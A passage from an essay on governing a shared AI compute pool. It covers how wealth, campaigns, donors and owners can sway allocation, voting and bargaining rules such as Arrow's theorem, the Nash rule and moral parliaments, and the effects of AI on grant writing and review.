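A cap on contributions removes the advantage of wealth only if nearly everyone can afford to give the maximum. Vouchers remove that advantage from the count altogether, although with a quadratic match they still favour the largest group. They also reveal less about how much people care, because using a voucher costs its holder no money.

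Holders might sell their vouchers too. With only 100 people in the pool, each voucher directs about $263,000 of compute, so a company could offer a tempting price. A secret ballot would help because the buyer could not check how the seller had voted.

### Campaigns before a public vote

In a budget vote, anyone can pay for advertising, mailing lists and staff who help supporters to vote. This spending brings a larger return when turnout is low, because under Equal Shares every voter directs an equal part of the pool. If our $26 million pool drew as many voters as Toulouse did in 2024 (7,260), each would direct about $3,600 of compute, and a hospital group that could recruit a voter for $50 would get back roughly 70 times what it spent. With as many voters as Warsaw (75,255), each would direct about $350. With a million voters, each would direct $26, and the hospital group would lose money.

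Cities publish vote counts but seldom what anyone spent to sway voters, so it is hard to say how often money has decided a participatory budget. Campaigns have probably been cheap because the sums at stake are small, which makes these votes weak evidence of how money would affect decisions about a valuable compute pool.

Voters can defy a rich industry on an issue they care about. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Americans rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. But people have a fair idea of what a data centre next door would mean for them. In a vote on protein folding, many would have little to go on except the campaign's own leaflet.

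### Sponsors of assemblies

Nobody can buy a seat in a properly run lottery, but a sponsor can still set the question and choose the experts. An assembly asked to divide 1,000 GPU-years among cancer, dementia and antibiotics cannot give any to AI safety, however well it deliberates.

Participants in the public exercises that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI sponsored never got to allocate compute. This kept the most expensive decisions off the agenda, whether or not anyone intended it. Nobody ran the same exercise under a different sponsor, so it is unknown how much a sponsor also influences the answers.

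After the lottery, the members become worth lobbying. Each member of Austria's Guter Rat had, on average, a say over €500,000. There is no sign that anyone tried to bribe them, but a company that wanted a share of a compute pool would have a strong motive to find out who was allocating it.

### Head starts in peer review

In peer review, wealth helps applicants before they apply. A rich university can pay staff to work on proposals and rent chips for a pilot experiment, at about $26,000 per GPU-year. The preliminary results would make the main project look more feasible, and Canada's reviewers now have to judge feasibility.

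Winning funding also makes it easier to win more. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared early-career researchers in the Netherlands who had scored just above and just below the line for a grant. Over the next eight years, those just above it won more than twice as much further funding, partly because people who missed out stopped applying. In the United States, Katz and Matter (2017) found in *The Biomedical Elite* that a small group of researchers and institutions had received a growing share of NIH funding since 1985.

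The best-funded laboratories may also do the best work, so concentrated funding doesn't prove capture. Li and Agha's results suggest that reviewers were not just rewarding prestige. The Dutch comparison is more troubling, since a tiny difference in scores can hardly explain such a large gap in later funding. None of these studies covered computing time, where a wealthy applicant who loses can rent chips instead.

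### Control over the pool itself

The owner of the compute has more influence over these decisions than any voter or donor. A company with 100,000 GPU-years that lets the public allocate 1,000 of them still controls the other 99%, however fair the procedure is.

The company can also undo part of the public's decision by cutting its own programmes. Suppose it already uses 500 GPU-years a year for medical research. It donates 1,000 GPU-years, the public gives 600 of them to medicine, and the company then ends its own medical programme. Medicine has gained only 100 GPU-years, and the company has recovered half of its gift for other uses. Outsiders could not detect this without figures for the company's whole compute budget.

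An owner who donates compute can also withdraw it, and that possibility alone may influence decisions. A manager who needs next year's donation has a reason to turn down a project that looks for faults in the donor's models. Even a sincere promise may not outlast a change of ownership or strategy. A trust controls Anthropic's board, but the company's planned stock market listing will put growing pressure on this arrangement, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. New shareholders might also question a compute donation.

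### What AI companies spent on politics in 2026

A law requiring companies to set compute aside would stop them from withdrawing it at will, so they would have good reason to fight over the law's terms. AI companies, executives and investors already gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the US midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

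Much of the money went to two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

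AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, by the count Stan cites. The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a Democratic primary candidate who co-authored New York's RAISE Act on AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Despite the larger spending on his side, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

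The industry did no better in the general election. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Senate candidate in South Carolina, its largest outlay on a competitive race, and the candidate lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI groups copied, had a similar year. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to backing candidates who lost. These results show that money cannot reliably buy an election when voters are paying attention, though it may still have affected the outcomes. Donors spend most where the race is close, and nobody knows how those races would have gone without them. White also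 says that much of these groups' power comes from lawmakers' fear of becoming a target, which affects how they vote between elections.

Lobbying happens further from public view. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). POGO notes that some of these companies favour more oversight, so not all of the money was spent opposing it.

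These sums are small beside the roughly $400 million a year that a 1% set-aside would cost Anthropic. A company facing that bill could spend $30 million a year on lobbying and expect to save money if it reduced the chance of the law passing by more than 7.5 percentage points. It might save even more by accepting the law and lobbying over its definitions. Few voters would notice a clause that let a company count its ordinary product testing as safety research.

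*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical scenario in which the rich gain political influence more easily as wealth becomes more concentrated, and control of institutions then makes it easier to get richer. The same cycle could start in a compute pool if a company used its award to develop a profitable drug and spent part of the profits on next year's campaign.

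### The OpenAI Foundation

Philanthropy gives the holders of AI wealth a more direct way to choose goals. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity. These assets were $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. The foundation gave away only about $41 million that year. It has since approved $1 billion of grant commitments in eight months, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). That $1 billion would pay for about 38 pools of 1,000 GPU-years.

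The foundation's board and staff direct this giving. The OpenAI Foundation lists three initial programmes, covering life sciences and disease, "AI resilience", and civil society. In October 2026 it announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits in community services, the arts and local journalism. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), community feedback helped shape the fund. Recipients can spend the money as they choose and don't have to use any particular AI product, which limits the foundation's influence over them. But the foundation chose the themes and the recipients.

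Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and critic of the industry, joined the board in September 2026 to help oversee safety at OpenAI, not to choose grants. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment suggests that the board will tolerate disagreement, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The value of the foundation's assets depends on OpenAI's success, and research that exposed serious dangers in OpenAI's models could reduce it.

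### Might the donors be right?

Defenders of large donors can reply that voters overlook important problems and that someone with money and conviction can correct this. The argument has some merit, since private donors paid for much of the early work on AI safety, when few governments were interested. The OpenAI Foundation's grants and projects cover disease research, AI risks and forecasts for small farmers, nearly the full range of goals in the example pool.

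In the example pool, a larger donation can improve the result. If each engineer gives about $2.08 instead of $1, safety gets exactly the 250 GPU-years its project needs, which is a better result if the project is as valuable as the engineers believe. But the rule also lets them give more than that. At $16 each, safety gets 719 GPU-years, nearly three times what its project needs, and the 265 left for medicine are too few for any of the three medical projects.

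The reply also justifies less than it seems to. A rich donor who thinks everyone else has overlooked safety can rent 250 GPU-years for about $6.6 million, which adds to the world's safety research without taking anything from the other 75 people. Being right about safety doesn't entitle anyone to spend $375 redirecting compute that was meant for everybody. The argument for letting donors steer is stronger when money can't buy what the project needs, such as access to an unreleased model. Even then, the donor could try to persuade an assembly.

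Organisers could test whether donors find neglected goals by recording which projects won only because of large gifts, then comparing those projects' results a few years later with the results of the projects they displaced. They would also have to check whether the donors stood to profit. A pharmaceutical investor's support for research on a neglected disease is more convincing evidence than support for a treatment the investor's own company sells.

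### Safeguards

Guaranteed funding does most to limit the owner's power. Before anyone votes, a company could transfer the right to use its chips for several years, much as Engelhorn put her money into a trust account. To stop the company from cutting its own research in response, the contract could require it to keep its research spending at the previous level, with an outside auditor to check. It is difficult to get a donor to agree to this, and several years is a long time to be tied to chips that may become outdated.

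Disclosure helps people judge a campaign, as long as the rules trace money through intermediaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which one watchdog considers a breach of disclosure rules. Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules, but argues that the real remedy is to end unlimited election spending. A compute pool has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the engineers would still direct 72% of the compute even if all their $16 gifts were public.

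A secretariat whose staff do not answer to the donor could write the question, choose the experts and screen the projects. It needs its own guaranteed budget and fixed terms of office, or it will still depend on the donor. Its staff would hold a good deal of power, though an assembly that reviewed their decisions each year would limit it.

Random selection protects an assembly from lobbying until the organisers announce the members, because lobbyists don't know whom to approach. Organisers could keep the names private until the final vote and require members to report any contact from interested parties. A lottery among good proposals gives similar protection in peer review. A famous name can still help an applicant get into the draw, but it cannot improve the odds of being drawn.

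Caps on awards stop any one institution from taking most of the pool, but they work less well for compute than for money. Giveth's cap of 5% per project would limit each project to 50 GPU-years in the example pool, which is too little to run any of the five projects. A cap on how much one institution can receive over several years would still allow an occasional large project.

Safeguards can also backfire. Lovén warns that partial reforms may do worse than none, because strategic actors exploit whatever the reforms leave out. Lovén gives no data, but the example pool shows how this could happen. Suppose the organisers cap gifts at $1 but do nothing about donors who act together. The 25 engineers donate $1 each and give the rest of their $400 to 375 friends, who each donate $1 to safety. With 400 donors, safety gets 977 of the 1,000 GPU-years, compared with 719 without the cap. The engineers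 could have done this before, but the cap gave them a reason to think of it.

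## What if people's values conflict?

The 100 people sharing the example pool would disagree about how to use it even if nobody bought influence or opened extra accounts. Evidence can settle some of these disagreements, but others would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

### Facts and values

Suppose Ana wants 400 GPU-years for AI safety testing and Ben wants 100. Ana expects the work to halve the risk of a serious accident, while Ben expects it to achieve almost nothing. A pilot study could bring them closer together. The organisers could also ask Ben how much he would give safety testing if Ana's forecast were right. If he says 300, their disagreement about facts accounts for 200 GPU-years of the gap and is worth investigating. The other 100 come from something else, perhaps Ben's view that patients alive today matter more than people an accident might harm in 50 years.

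Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a case in which people agree on the facts but disagree about what to do, so learning more about the situation won't help them agree. Water is about to flood two mineshafts, one with 10 giraffes in it and the other with 20 canaries, and there is time to block only one. Someone who counts all animals equally saves the canaries. Someone who counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe saves the giraffes, because the 20 canaries then count for only as much as 5 giraffes.

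A compute pool raises several conflicts of this kind:

- Present and future people: a malaria drug helps patients soon, while research on preventing catastrophes may mostly help people who are not yet born.
- One's own country and the world: taxpayers who fund a national pool may want it to study dementia at home before crop disease abroad.
- Humans and animals: AI that makes poultry farming cheaper could lower food prices and make hens' lives worse.
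- Knowledge and relief of suffering: some people think the Navier–Stokes proof was worth having for its own sake, and others would have spent the compute on patients.
- Whether to do the work at all: some people object to certain AI research however small its share of the pool.

### What people say they want

Curing disease was the most popular hope for AI in a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over that Anthropic (2026) published in June. YouGov ran the survey online in November and December 2025 and weighted the answers to match the US population. Respondents chose their top three hopes from a list of 17, and 48% included curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's. Helping people with disabilities came second with 36%, and technological progress got 23%.

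That is good evidence that a pool with no medical research would disappoint a lot of Americans, but it doesn't show how much compute medicine should get. Someone who puts medicine first might give it 400 GPU-years or 900. People can also pick three hopes without giving anything up, whereas giving medicine more of the pool leaves less compute for something else.

The same survey included a question about what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity. Among their top three answers, 44% of respondents included putting safety before growth and 27% included slowing AI development for safety. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts.

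The interviews with Claude users mentioned earlier gave a different result. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries told an AI interviewer in December 2025 what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Claude then sorted each person's answer into one main category. About 19% wanted to do better or more meaningful work, and only 9.4% wanted AI to solve problems of society such as disease, poverty or climate change. The two results may be compatible, because the interviewer asked what AI would do "for you" and the respondents already used Claude, often at work.

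Priorities also varied by region. Learning was the main hope of 14% of users in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% worldwide. Weak governance of AI worried 18% of users in North America, compared with 12% in East Asia, where more people worried about losing the ability to think for themselves. Only 6.7% of all users raised existential risk, such as humans losing control of AI.

These users are a poor guide to what the world wants. About 23,000 of them lived in North America and about 5,000 in South Asia, which has roughly five times as many people as North America. Anthropic, which sells AI, also ran or commissioned both studies, although it did publish the finding that Americans trust AI companies least.

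Neither study sampled AI researchers or medical specialists, so neither can show how far experts' priorities differ from the public's. The closest available substitute for experts is the 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home. They worried less than other Americans about every harm on the list and were much less inclined to slow AI down, but about as many supported a role for government (74% against 71%). Heavy use may not have caused the differences, since enthusiasts adopt new technology first.

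### Why every voting rule has a fault

Suppose the pool could serve only one goal, and that no goal had a majority behind it:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Medicine | AI safety | Crops |
| 35 | AI safety | Crops | Medicine |
| 25 | Crops | Medicine | AI safety |

Medicine beats AI safety by 65 votes to 35, and AI safety beats crops by 75 to 25. But crops beat medicine by 60 to 40, so whichever goal wins, a majority prefers another.

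Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second avoids this cycle. AI safety wins with 110 points, ahead of medicine with 105 and crops with 85. But the winner can depend on whether the last-place goal is an option. If the crop researchers withdraw their application, medicine beats AI safety by 65 votes to 35.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that such trouble is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists the conditions he placed on a method for combining people's rankings into a collective one. The method must handle any set of rankings, respect a preference that everyone shares, and not let any one person's preferences always prevail. It must compare two options using only how people rank those two, and it must produce a consistent ranking, not a cycle. With three or more options, no method meets all of these conditions. Majority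 votes between pairs of goals can produce a cycle, and the points system can change the order of two goals because of how people rank other goals.

Some rules can still be better than others despite Arrow's theorem. A designer has to choose which of its conditions to give up, and in practice occasional cycles may matter less than letting weak applicants change the winner.

The theorem also applies to dividing the pool, because people can rank divisions too. In the example above, any two groups could outvote the third and take its share. But dividing the pool allows compromises that a single winner rules out, such as giving the three goals 400, 350 and 250 GPU-years. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) argues that picking a single outcome is unfair on its face when a mixture is available. One of its examples is a public broadcaster that divides its hours between languages instead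 of broadcasting only in the most common one.

### Three rules for the example pool

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. A rule can do more if it also uses how much each person benefits. In the original example of 60, 25 and 15 people, each person cares about one goal, and we can measure their benefit by the GPU-years that goal receives.

| What the rule maximises | Medicine | AI safety | Crops |
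|---|---|---|---|
| The total of everyone's benefits | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The product of everyone's benefits | 600 | 250 | 150 |
| The smallest benefit anyone gets | 333 | 333 | 333 |

Moving a GPU-year from AI safety to medicine benefits 60 people and makes 25 worse off, so the total benefit keeps rising until medicine has everything. Using this rule means accepting that a gain for many people can justify leaving the rest with nothing. Someone also has to compare how much each person benefits. If each safety supporter gained three times as much from a GPU-year as anyone else, the 25 would count as 75 and AI safety would get the whole pool.

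The second rule takes its name from the mathematician John Nash. With m, s and c as the three shares, it maximises

m⁶⁰ × s²⁵ × c¹⁵

The Nash rule never leaves a group like these with nothing, because the product is zero if any share is zero. The product is largest when 60/m = 25/s = 15/c, which gives 600, 250 and 150. The Method of Equal Shares gave the three groups the same amounts. The Nash rule counts a 1% gain equally whoever receives it, which is a value judgement, so tripling the benefit to each safety supporter would not change the allocation. This saves the organisers the very hard task of comparing benefits between people, but it also gives a patient's desperate need no more weight than a mathematician's curiosity.

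The third rule puts the worst-off person first and ignores how many people support each goal. Aziz and colleagues point out that it treats a group who all agree as one person. Each of the 15 crop supporters therefore directs 22 GPU-years, while each of the 60 medical supporters directs fewer than 6. They think such a rule makes sense for essential training that every member of a club needs, but not for public budgets. The result also depends on how the organisers define a goal. If the 60 medical supporters split evenly into a cancer group and a dementia group, the four groups get 250 GPU-years each, and medicine's total rises from 333 to 500. Under the Nash rule, medicine's total stays at 600 after the split.

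The Nash rule has another advantage when people would be happy with several goals. Italian taxpayers can direct 0.5% of their income tax to a non-profit organisation, and more than 10 million did so in 2017. But *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) points out that each of them names only one organisation, so nobody finds out which others they would gladly support. Suppose the medical and crop supporters would be just as happy with research on protein structures, which could help both fields. The Nash rule would give this shared goal 750 GPU-years and AI safety 250. Medical supporters would gain 150 GPU-years, crop supporters would gain 600, and safety supporters would lose nothing.

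People can exploit the Nash rule by hiding what they like. Suppose the crop supporters value protein research slightly less than crop research, at 0.9 per GPU-year instead of 1. If they are honest, the rule gives all 750 GPU-years to protein research, which is worth 675 to them. If they claim to care only about crops, protein research gets 600 and crop research gets 150, which is worth 690 to them. The medical supporters lose 150 GPU-years of protein research.

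Redesigning the rule cannot remove this problem completely. Aziz and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no rule can always meet all three of these conditions: each of n people gets at least 1/n of the pool for goals they like, honesty is everyone's best policy, and no change to the outcome would help someone without hurting anyone else.

### Combining people's budgets

In the earlier assembly example, the 60 medical supporters wanted to split the pool 700/150/150 between medicine, AI safety and crops. The 25 safety supporters wanted 400/500/100, and the 15 crop supporters wanted 400/200/400. Taking the average rewarded exaggeration, and taking the median favoured the majority.

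The majority's advantage can be extreme. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, imagine 100 voters who want the whole budget for one project and 99 who want it all for another. The division closest to the voters' wishes overall gives everything to the 100. Their alternative, called independent markets, adds imaginary answers to the real ones. For 100 voters, it works like this:

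1. For each goal, add 101 imaginary answers, evenly spaced from zero up to some top value.
2. Take the median of the 201 answers.
3. Adjust the top value, which is the same for every goal, until the medians add up to the whole pool.

For the assembly, the right top value is 1,000, so the imaginary answers are 0, 10, 20 and so on. For medicine, the lowest 101 answers are the 40 members' answers of 400 and the 61 imaginary answers from 0 to 600, so the median is 600. The same steps give AI safety 250 and crops 150.

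| Method | Medicine | AI safety | Crops | Crops if the 15 demand all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 580 | 245 | 175 | 265 |
| Median | 700 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Independent markets | 600 | 250 | 150 | 150 |

The crop supporters gain nothing by exaggerating, yet the minorities keep their influence. Freeman and colleagues explain why with a game that has the same result. Each person gets one credit per goal and spends it if they think the goal is getting too little. When medicine gets 600, AI safety 250 and crops 150, 60 people want more for medicine, 25 for AI safety and 15 for crops. The credits spent are in the same proportions as the division, and demanding 1,000 instead of 400 doesn't give anyone an extra credit.

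Freeman and colleagues prove that lying never helps a person who acts alone and judges a division by adding up how far each share is from their ideal. But not everyone judges that way: a safety supporter who knows that the only good project needs 250 GPU-years will see 240 as no better than zero.

The method can also miss changes that would help one person without hurting anyone else. In another of their examples, converted here to GPU-years, three people want to split 1,000 GPU-years among three goals as 0/500/500, 500/500/0 and 900/0/100. Independent markets gives 400/400/200. Moving 100 GPU-years from the third goal to the second would bring the result closer to the second person's ideal and keep it just as far from the other two's. Every proportional rule of this type sometimes misses such a change.

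Proportionality is a modest guarantee here because it applies only when each voter wants the whole budget to go to one goal. When voters want to split the budget, the result can be far from the average of their proposals. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) implies that, with three goals, even the best rules of this type can allocate about a third of the budget differently from the average. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024), de Berg, Freeman and colleagues found rules of other types that also discourage lying, but proved that the same limits on fairness apply to them. Independent markets would still be a sensible choice for a pool whose organisers expect voters to exaggerate.

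### A parliament of moral views

One person's values may also conflict. A programme director might be torn between helping people alive now and protecting future generations. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest that such a person imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The delegates bargain and then vote.

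In one example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% probability to the view that only human welfare counts, which makes the pie the best choice because she would enjoy it most. She gives 30% to the view that pigs count but clams don't, 10% to the view that all animals count, and 20% to the view that eating pork is always wrong. If she follows the most likely view, she orders the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the clams, which have a 50% chance. The parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

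The delegates compromise because they believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. Even a 60% majority thinks it has a 40% chance of losing, so it has a reason to bargain. The delegates don't know that the option with the most votes actually wins. This works only with imaginary delegates, and Newberry and Ord concede that real politicians would see through it. A real assembly would have to choose the winner by lottery, and if nobody compromised, crop research would have a 15% chance of getting the entire pool.

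The main alternative is to score each option under every moral view, multiply the scores by the views' probabilities and add them up. This requires a common scale for very different views, and a view with enormous stakes can dominate the total. Suppose the director gives 1% probability to a view on which protecting trillions of future people matters a billion times more than anything else the pool could do. That view would determine the use of every GPU-year, whereas in the parliament it would have one delegate in a hundred.

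Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the parliament can fall into the same voting cycles as real voters. Delegates who settle each year's pool separately can't trade a concession this year for a bigger one next year, but settling everything at once is too complicated to be practical. Newberry and Ord also admit that a full set of rules for the parliament may be about as hard to find as an ideal system of government.

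Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imagined debate with a formula. They choose the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

where u is how good the option is according to each view, d is how good that view considers the fallback if there is no agreement, and p is the view's probability. This is the Nash rule with a fallback added.

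The fallback strongly affects the result. If the three groups in the example pool get nothing unless they agree, the formula gives 600, 250 and 150. If medicine would get 400 GPU-years anyway and the others nothing, it gives medicine 760, AI safety 150 and crops 90. Medicine gets more because it has less to lose if the groups fail to agree, even though nobody's values have changed. In a real negotiation, whoever sets the fallback can shift the result. For moral views in one person's head, there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, so the choice of fallback is partly arbitrary.

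Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also find that the formula's results depend on whether decisions are taken separately or together. In their example, a woman equally torn between two moral views must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. If she takes the choices separately, the formula's answer is to toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, its answer is to let the two die and fund the work on extinction, because each view then prevails on the choice that matters more under that view. A pool's organisers might find similar trades by negotiating the division of compute and the limits on its use together.

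Another objection is that the formula rates splitting a donation no higher than gambling it. For a donor torn between poverty and animal welfare, it recommends dividing the money in proportion to the probabilities, but a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum scores just as well. Most people who want to split their donations would not accept that. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in their draft that adding up weighted scores was better, but the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves the question open.

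### Vetoes and red lines

Dividing a pool into shares works badly when one group's project undoes another's. Kaczmarek and colleagues defend proportional shares in simple cases, but they also imagine a donor torn between a view that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she splits her savings between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Paying for malaria nets would be better on both views. Two groups in a compute pool could waste their shares in the same way by building AI tools to campaign on opposite sides of a dispute.

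Rights are even harder to divide. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and note that dangling only his legs over the track would not half-respect his rights. Similarly, if 10 of the 100 people believe nobody should use AI to design viruses, even for vaccine research, cutting that project from 300 GPU-years to 270 does not give them a tenth of what they want.

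The organisers could give everyone a veto, but then few projects would survive. If each of 100 people has a 2% chance of vetoing a project, the project has only a 13% chance of avoiding one. Requiring 25 objections to block a project would prevent this, but the 25 safety supporters could then threaten to block every medical project until they got more compute. A veto can also harm people by stopping a treatment that would have worked.

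A better approach is to agree on a short list of forbidden uses before anyone knows which projects will apply. It might include work that could help someone make a biological weapon, or the use of patients' records without consent. People have less reason to bend a rule for their own side when they do not yet know whose project it will block. An independent panel could then apply the list and publish its reasons. This would not satisfy everyone, but it would limit vetoes to objections that many people recognise as more than a preference for another project.

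People who want less AI work overall are harder to accommodate. A ballot that offers medicine, AI safety and crops has no option for the 27% of Americans who put slowing AI among their top three answers. The organisers could let each voter leave their 10 GPU-years unused, but this would not slow AI if the owner then rented those chips to someone else.

### People with no vote

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that every person and community affected by AI has a right to help shape it. They propose local AI councils, public audits and other forms of participation. People in other countries could take part if the organisers invited them, but future generations and animals cannot. They need someone to represent them, and they can't remove a representative who does it badly.

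Suppose the organisers add 20 delegates for future generations to the 100 voters, and all 20 support AI safety. Under the Nash rule, medicine gets 500 GPU-years, AI safety 375 and crops 125. The safety project now has more than the 250 it needs, but the crop project no longer has the 150 it needs and cannot run, so farmers who need help now lose out to people who are not yet born. Choosing the number of delegates is also a value judgement. If every possible future person had a vote, the 100 living voters would hardly count. With no delegates, future people would depend entirely on the generosity of the living.

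Some projects appeal to people on both sides of such a conflict. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals count morally. Cash for poor people scores 10 on either view. Leaflets promoting veganism score 20 if animals count and 0 if they don't. Eradicating a disease that harms both people and animals scores 15 if animals count and 9 if they don't. If the two views are equally likely and the fallback is worth zero on both, the Nash rule picks the disease project, because 15 × 9 is more than 10 × 10 or 20 × 0. A pool's organisers could ask applicants to look for projects like this, but they would still have to guess the scores for those who can't speak for themselves.

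## What changes when AI takes part in the decision?

Peer review, assemblies and public votes all depend on people to write proposals, judge them, discuss them and choose among them. AI models already do some of this work. They can greatly reduce the effort it takes people, but this causes problems wherever a method relied on a proposal or a vote requiring someone's effort.

### Proposals that take no effort to write

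According to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, applications to 12 research funders grew by 57% between 2022 and 2025. Most of that growth came after 2024, when the increase since 2022 was only 17%. Growth over the full period ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who did the analysis, think AI caused a significant part of the increase. They concede that nobody can yet pinpoint its effect, as Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports.

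AI is not the only cause of the rise in grant applications. The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its latest Starting Grants, up from 4,807, and the projected success rate fell from 8.8% to 4.8%. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) notes that the council had opened the competition to people up to ten years past their PhD, whereas applicants previously had to be two to seven years past it. Salmon's *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (2026) adds that tighter finances have made British researchers compete harder for the grants that remain.

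With three reviews per application, a 57% increase in Canada's 702 compute applications would raise the load on each of its 100 volunteers from 21 reviews to 33. The change in quality may matter more than the workload. The share of applications below the quality threshold fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. Some proposals may be better, but if AI is turning weak ideas into respectable text, reviewers lose the task they do best, spotting weak proposals, and are left ranking strong ones.

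AI may also make proposals more alike. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied confidential proposals from two large American universities along with all public awards from NSF and NIH. They estimated AI use from the wording of abstracts and compared proposals by the same researcher. Going from low to high AI use moved NSF awards about 5 percentile points closer to what the agency had recently funded, and NIH awards about 4 points. Blander wording probably doesn't fully explain the effect, because having AI rewrite abstracts from 2021 barely changed this measure of similarity.

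At NIH, high AI use was also associated with a success rate about 4 percentage points higher and 5% more publications, but not with more highly cited papers. At NSF, it had no detectable association with either success or publications. These are correlations, and a researcher might use more AI on a safe proposal than on an adventurous one. Still, people who run a compute pool and want unusual ideas should worry, since human reviewers already tend to mark such ideas down.

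NIH announced in July 2025 that it would not accept applications "substantially developed by AI" as an applicant's original work. It also limits each lead researcher to six applications a year, according to *The AI Grant Writing Paradox* (Griffin, 2026). Rees and Wilsdon consider bans unenforceable. They would judge researchers more on their past work and less on the written proposal, but that would favour people who have already won grants.

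From October 2026, UKRI is limiting applications where it expects very many, interviewing applicants for riskier awards, letting staff reject some applications early, and having more applicants review one another. Limits also have a drawback, because universities must then choose which proposals to send, and Salmon cites a review warning that some are less experienced at selection. A compute pool could also give promising applicants a small trial allocation and judge what they do with it, an option cash funders mostly lack. This would help because trial results are harder to fake than a well-written plan.

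In participatory budgeting, AI drafting could help people who have a good idea but find official forms difficult. Sousa, Machado and Vaz (2025), in *Generative AI as a catalyst for democratic Innovation*, propose adding it to São Paulo's online platform, Participe+, but have not tested it. Participation in the city's budget process rose from 2,097 people to 12,354 when the platform opened in 2020, without AI, so a simpler way to take part may matter more than help with writing. More fluent proposals would also mean more work for the officials who check costs and feasibility.

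### AI as a reviewer

AI review is affordable, but it is hard to know whether the scores are any good. Having a strong model review each of the 702 Canadian applications ten times, at 30,000 tokens per review, would cost about $10,500 at the token price Willison used for OpenAI's mathematics.

In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), Thelwall, Pride and colleagues tested six models on 2,267 British applications. The best was Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose scores they averaged over ten differently worded prompts. They compared its ranking with the rankings by the original reviewers and by the panel members who later judged the shortlist. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The last column below converts each correlation into how often two judges would agree on which of two applications is better, assuming scores follow a bell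 curve.

| Who is compared | Rank correlation | Agreement on a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers | 0.24 | 58% |
| The model and a reviewer | 0.19 | 56% |
| Two panel members | 0.38 | 63% |
| The model and a panel member | 0.14 | 55% |

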